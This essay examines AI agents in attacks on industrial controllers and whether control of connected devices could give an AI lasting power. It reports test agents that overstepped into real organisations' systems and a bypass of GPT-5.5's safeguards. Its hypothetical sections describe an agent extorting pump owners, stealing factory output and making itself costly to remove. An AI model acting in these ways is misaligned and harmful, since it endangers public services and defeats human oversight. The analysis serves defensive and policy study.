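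The most capable models have been closed, so their developers can monitor users and block some requests. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without that supervision. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind. If that gap also applied to Mythos Preview, announced in April, a comparable open model would have been due between August and November. AISI warns that its measurements can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump in capability. Closed models aren't fully protected either. The Decoder reports that AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of work.

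### Test agents that reached real organisations

An agent can also get into outside systems during a test without an attacker directing it. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. Agents working on a security challenge had carried out sustained and potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. AISI had run the challenge 122 times with several models, giving them access to the open internet and disabling some safety filters. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it.

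OpenAI says the evaluation began on 25 July, three days before AISI noticed the transfers. OpenAI counts 19 events, of which two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involved another company's models.

These accounts concern data and computer networks, and don't show that an agent operated physical equipment. But an agent with open internet access could mistake an exposed controller for part of its test and send it commands. Laboratories could prevent this by blocking all connections to addresses outside the test, which is more reliable than telling the agent to stay within it.

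### Which obstacle is falling?

AI helps little in finding exposed controllers, since even the attackers in the Siemens case relied on ordinary scanning services. It helps more inside a company's network, where there is no public list of machines and an intruder may not recognise them. In Monterrey, Claude found and identified the machines for an attacker who showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems.

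The evidence is strongest for AI agents' ability to write hacking tools. Dragos estimates that Claude cut days or weeks of programming to hours. But faster programming doesn't necessarily mean more damage. The intruders who disrupted water systems in July mostly changed passwords and network addresses, which takes little new software. AI-written tools would be more useful to someone attacking many makes of controller at once.

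Claude recognised the gateway, a commercial product with published documentation, but it didn't learn about the physical process behind it, such as which pump serves which district or what happens to the pressure when that pump stops. Help Net Security therefore goes too far when it argues that a model able to recognise a gateway and explain its importance supplies the know-how whose shortage has held back attacks on industry.

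CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older study from Georgetown University, predicted that machine-learning models of industrial processes would help advanced attackers avoid failures but would not help less skilled ones. AI did help the Monterrey attacker, who wasn't skilled in industrial systems, but only with choosing a target. CSET's prediction still fits the known campaigns when it comes to understanding the industrial process itself.

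Public AI models may also give attackers a new place to steal plant documents. According to Help Net Security, the security company Kaspersky thinks industrial firms are asking public AI models about problems with their control systems. If an engineer uploads drawings or a labelled program, anyone who breaks into the engineer's AI account could find the details that Claude lacked in Monterrey.

Cooling Tower is the best evidence that an agent can complete an industrial attack alone, but an agent may need little understanding of the process to finish seven steps along a prepared route. A better test would require the agent to bring a slow-responding process to a chosen state and hold it there, using a controller with unlabelled registers, while staff react to alarms. Passing this test would be much stronger evidence that AI can replace months of reconnaissance.

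### The same tools in defence

Defenders already have much of the process knowledge that intruders lack, because they have labelled programs, drawings and staff who know how the plant behaves. A model that is poor at guessing what a register means may still be useful to an engineer who can give it that information.

The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory worked with Anthropic on ALOHA, a system that recreates known attacks so that defenders can practise against them. A person describes an attack, and Claude works out the steps needed to imitate it. AFCEA reports that this cuts the work from weeks to hours. A plant could then rehearse more attacks each year, though this helps only if staff fix the weaknesses they find.

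AI can also monitor the physical process. *AI Driven Cybersecurity Framework* (2026) describes work on software that detects abnormal behaviour in the control systems of nuclear reactors cooled by liquid sodium. The researchers use a test facility so they can simulate attacks without endangering a reactor. It has real pumps, sensors and industrial controllers, and runs at up to 1,200°F (about 650°C). Temperatures and flows depend on each other, so an intruder who falsified one reading would have to keep it consistent with many others. The software could detect a mismatch that an operator watching one screen would miss.

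Forescout recommends using AI to examine controller software, sort security warnings and look for exposed equipment. It also recommends that experts check the results, because false leads like those in its experiment could mislead defenders too. Finding flaws faster also helps defenders less in a factory than in an office. A company can often update an office program overnight, but a plant may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update a controller, and an intruder can use the flaw until then.

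Forescout also warns that defenders who need a person to approve every action may become too slow if attackers automate their attacks. It advises companies to decide in advance which responses software may carry out by itself and how staff can reverse them. Which responses to automate depends on how soon a stoppage does harm. If software disconnects a controller by mistake, the risk is usually smaller at a town's well than in a data centre's cooling system.

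## Could control of connected devices give an AI system lasting power?

An AI system that could operate thousands of pumps, locks and heaters could do a lot of harm, but to gain lasting power it would have to keep its control after people noticed and tried to take it away. Access to scattered devices probably wouldn't be enough. A more likely source of lasting power is control that owners grant and later find too expensive to withdraw.

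### The sceptical argument

The argument against lasting power has four premises.

1. A device can do only the job its owner installed it for.
2. Stopping a process is easier than making it produce something new.
3. People on site can disconnect the device.
4. An AI system needs the same electricity and networks that it would disrupt.

If all four are true, an AI system that seized many devices could interrupt services for a while. It couldn't build anything with the devices or keep control of them, and the worst disruption would also shut down the AI system.

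*Memetic Judo #2*, a forum post about common arguments on AI risk, discusses a version of the fourth premise: an AI system wouldn't turn against people while it depended on them to maintain its servers and power supply. The author disagrees, and thinks people who make this argument usually haven't considered how much a system without a body could do.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* that people can keep control of AI. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Growing capability could give AI systems more power, and people could then lose control of them. Writers who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it the right aims. Narayanan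 and Kapoor would rather prevent capability from turning into power.

Many of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend already exist in homes and plants. Software gets only the access it needs, as when an owner doesn't give an agent control of the front-door lock. A machine goes to a safe state when it malfunctions, and designers make actions reversible where they can. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because the approval tends to become a formality or the company loses out to a less careful competitor.

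They expect market forces to be the main thing keeping AI under control, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. But crashes are easy to see, whereas a factory whose staff slowly forget how to run it without AI may look efficient for years, with no visible failure for the market to react to.

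In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor clarify and maintain their position. They write that many limits on AI systems' power are "(and should be) external to those systems", so an AI system can't remove them by improving its own design. They add that controlling AI without first giving it the right aims "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They concede that they should have said more about self-improving AI, and about preparing for widespread smaller harms as well as catastrophes.

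A spring-loaded relief valve is a good example of an external limit. Trained staff are another, but only while the owner keeps paying and training them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss an agent that controls almost every consumer device. They worry that it could misbehave and cause catastrophic data loss, but they consider such a concentration of power a bigger problem than the data loss. They don't mention what the agent could do with heaters or locks.

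*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum reply, argues that AI isn't necessarily continuous with earlier technologies just because its effects are gradual. The criticism is fair because people might still be unable to reverse a handover of control that took thirty years.

### How a digital system could gain physical means

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) considers AI systems that seek power in ways their developers didn't intend. He thinks such a system could control automated factories, vehicles and electrical grids much more easily than infrastructure that needs human labour. General-purpose robots and flexible automated manufacturing seem especially important to him because they would give the system many more options for what to build.

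A system could also pay, persuade or threaten people, or earn money by selling useful services. Carlsmith lists attacks on food, water and energy supplies as one way a system could threaten people to get something else.

He doesn't assume that any of this would succeed. Manufacturing needs equipment that is hard to hide, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars. He finds it plausible that AI systems will seize infrastructure. He also finds it plausible that people will contain them and then respond with product recalls, new laws or even bans on some automated systems. His list of mechanisms includes grids and factories, but he doesn't discuss their controllers or how an AI system would keep control of a plant after the staff noticed.

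Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book mainly claims that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI. Their online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, argues that an AI system could get help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking people, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. It could also take over robots by hacking or deception, or companies might put it in charge of whole fleets. A superintelligent system might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

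Yudkowsky and Soares don't mention industrial controllers in the supplement, and their present-day examples are weak evidence for lasting control. In one, a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. Getting people to show up for one evening is much easier than getting them to run a power station for years.

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that even AI systems of roughly human ability could be dangerous if there were enough of them. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet. Numbers would also matter in an attack on equipment, because a thousand copies of an agent could attack many plants at once, while a single agent attacking them one at a time would alert the later ones.

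### Control that people hand over

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence even if no AI system sought power. A company that let AI choose its investments and suppliers could outcompete one where people checked every decision, so other companies would copy it. The economy now serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people need.

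Kulveit and colleagues warn that such an economy might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive, and that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. These claims are about whole economies, and the chapter on the economy doesn't discuss controllers, manual operation or who could switch a plant off.

One of their mechanisms does apply directly to plants. They expect companies to invest less in human skills once they think a task will be automated, even before the technology is ready. A water utility that expected an AI system to run its pumps in five years might stop training operators now, and could depend on the system by the time it arrived.

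*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, argues that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters for physical work because, if progress stalled before machines could repair a burst pipe, utilities would still need repair crews, who could refuse to work.

### What can an intruder make a device do?

Most connected devices can do only one job. A pump moves water through the pipes attached to it, and no command can make it weld. The computer inside may be able to run other software, as Mirai showed, but new software doesn't change what the device can physically do.

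Industrial robots and computer-controlled machine tools are the main exceptions. A milling machine cuts whatever shape its program describes, within the limits of its tools and the metal someone has loaded. Some single-purpose equipment could also be useful to an AI system. Controlling the cooling and door locks at its own data centre might help the system keep running, although staff could still cut the power.

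Stopping a process is also much easier than producing something with it. If a production run has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the run only about 36% of the time, assuming errors are independent. A failure at any one step, however, can stop the line. In the known attacks on industrial equipment, the intruders didn't use it to make anything.

This difficulty protects a plant much better from intruders than from an agent that already has permission to run it, because that agent starts with working programs, trained staff and regular deliveries of materials.

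### Disruption as a threat

An AI system might also gain something lasting from devices it controls only briefly. It could stop one pump to prove it had access, then demand money or computing time for leaving hundreds of others alone. It could keep whatever the owners handed over, even if they disconnected every pump the next day.

But a threat also alerts the owners. An owner who learns that an intruder can reach a small pumping station can often unplug its modem within hours. The threat is stronger if the owner can't find the intruder's access or needs the equipment to stay connected. Victims also need a reason to believe that paying will end the danger.

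A group linked to Iran presented the 2026 attacks on American water systems as a warning to the United States, but the attacks don't seem to have won the group any concessions. Threatening one company's factory might work better, because the company could decide that paying would cost less than losing a week of production.

### When staff can't take over

Disconnecting a controller may take a minute, but the plant then needs people who know how to run it without one. Most of the American utilities attacked in July 2026 had such people, but there might not be enough of them if thousands of sites failed at once.

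Some processes are too fast for manual control. Narayanan and Kapoor give nuclear reactors as an example, and point out that narrow automatic tools handle the fast parts while people control the overall system. If a plant running such a process disconnects its AI system, it has to shut down or switch to a simpler automatic controller. A company that removed its older controls to save money, instead of keeping them as a backup as Google did, could only shut down.

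A safe shutdown still ends the AI system's control of the plant, so people on site can nearly always physically stop it. They may be unwilling to do so if a shutdown would leave a city without water or bankrupt the company. Carlsmith expects a similar reluctance to hold a system back before deployment, because the more useful it proves in tests, the harder it is to resist using it, especially when competitors are using similar systems.

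### Dependence on the same power supply

An AI system that blacked out a continent would probably shut down many of the computers it ran on. Data centres have backup generators, but these need fuel. A system trying to keep running therefore has a good reason to avoid the most extreme disruption.

Smaller attacks carry much less risk for the AI system. Stopping one town's well doesn't affect a data centre 1,000 kilometres away, and a system with copies in several countries could survive a local power cut. The system's dependence on infrastructure also doesn't prevent mistakes like the one that ruined Forescout's test controller.

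Over several years, an AI system would depend more on people, because servers and electrical transformers wear out and people make and install the replacements. But people can keep the equipment running without approving of the AI system's aims. A technician who repairs a substation for wages may not know whose computers it supplies. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but someone doing an ordinary paid job wouldn't need that kind of persuasion.

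Technicians could refuse to do the repairs, but enough of them would first have to agree there was a problem. Carlsmith uses climate change to show that warnings aren't always enough. Scientists began to reach a consensus on it in the 1980s, but emissions were still a problem more than thirty years later.

### A thousand pumps or one factory

The following hypothetical comparison uses invented numbers. In each case, an agent has one week to gain as much lasting power as it can.

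In the first case, the agent has write access to one well pump in each of 1,000 towns. Each pump supplies 2,000 people through a water tower that holds two days' supply. On Monday morning the agent stops every pump and locks the controllers. Staff in 700 towns restart their pumps by hand the same day. The other 300 towns wait for visiting crews, each of which can restart two pumps a day.

| Result | With 50 crews | With 10 crews |
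|---|---|---|
| Towns without water on Wednesday morning | 100 | 260 |
| People without water on Wednesday morning | 200,000 | 520,000 |
| Towns still without water on Sunday evening | 0 | 160 |

The number of crews matters a great deal to the towns but has little effect on what the agent gains. The agent has produced nothing, and it loses each pump when a crew disconnects the controller. Extortion is its best chance of keeping something. If 50 utilities each paid $20,000, the agent would still have $1 million to spend on computing or human helpers after losing every pump.

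In the second case, the owner of one automated factory has put the agent in charge of production schedules, machine settings and orders for materials. The factory makes 10,000 small electric motors a day, worth $50 each. If the agent recorded 1% of the week's output as scrap and had an accomplice sell it, the 700 motors would bring in $35,000. The agent couldn't make computer chips there, because the factory lacks the materials and the machines, which would take more than a week to install.

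After a week, successful extortion has earned the agent far more than the factory has. But the agent still controls the factory, and if nobody noticed the missing motors, a year of thefts would be worth about $1.8 million. A factory that made robots or machine tools could give the agent more, because some of its products could do further physical work.

The agent could also gain influence without stealing anything. If the factory could no longer run without it, removing it would cost the owner $500,000 in lost output each day until a replacement was working, so an owner who had begun to distrust the agent might still keep it.

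The owner could measure this dependence by running the factory without the agent one planned day a year. If the staff managed half the usual output, the test would cost $250,000 in lost production. If they couldn't run the line at all, the owner would find out while the agent was still cooperating and there was time to train people or install a backup controller.
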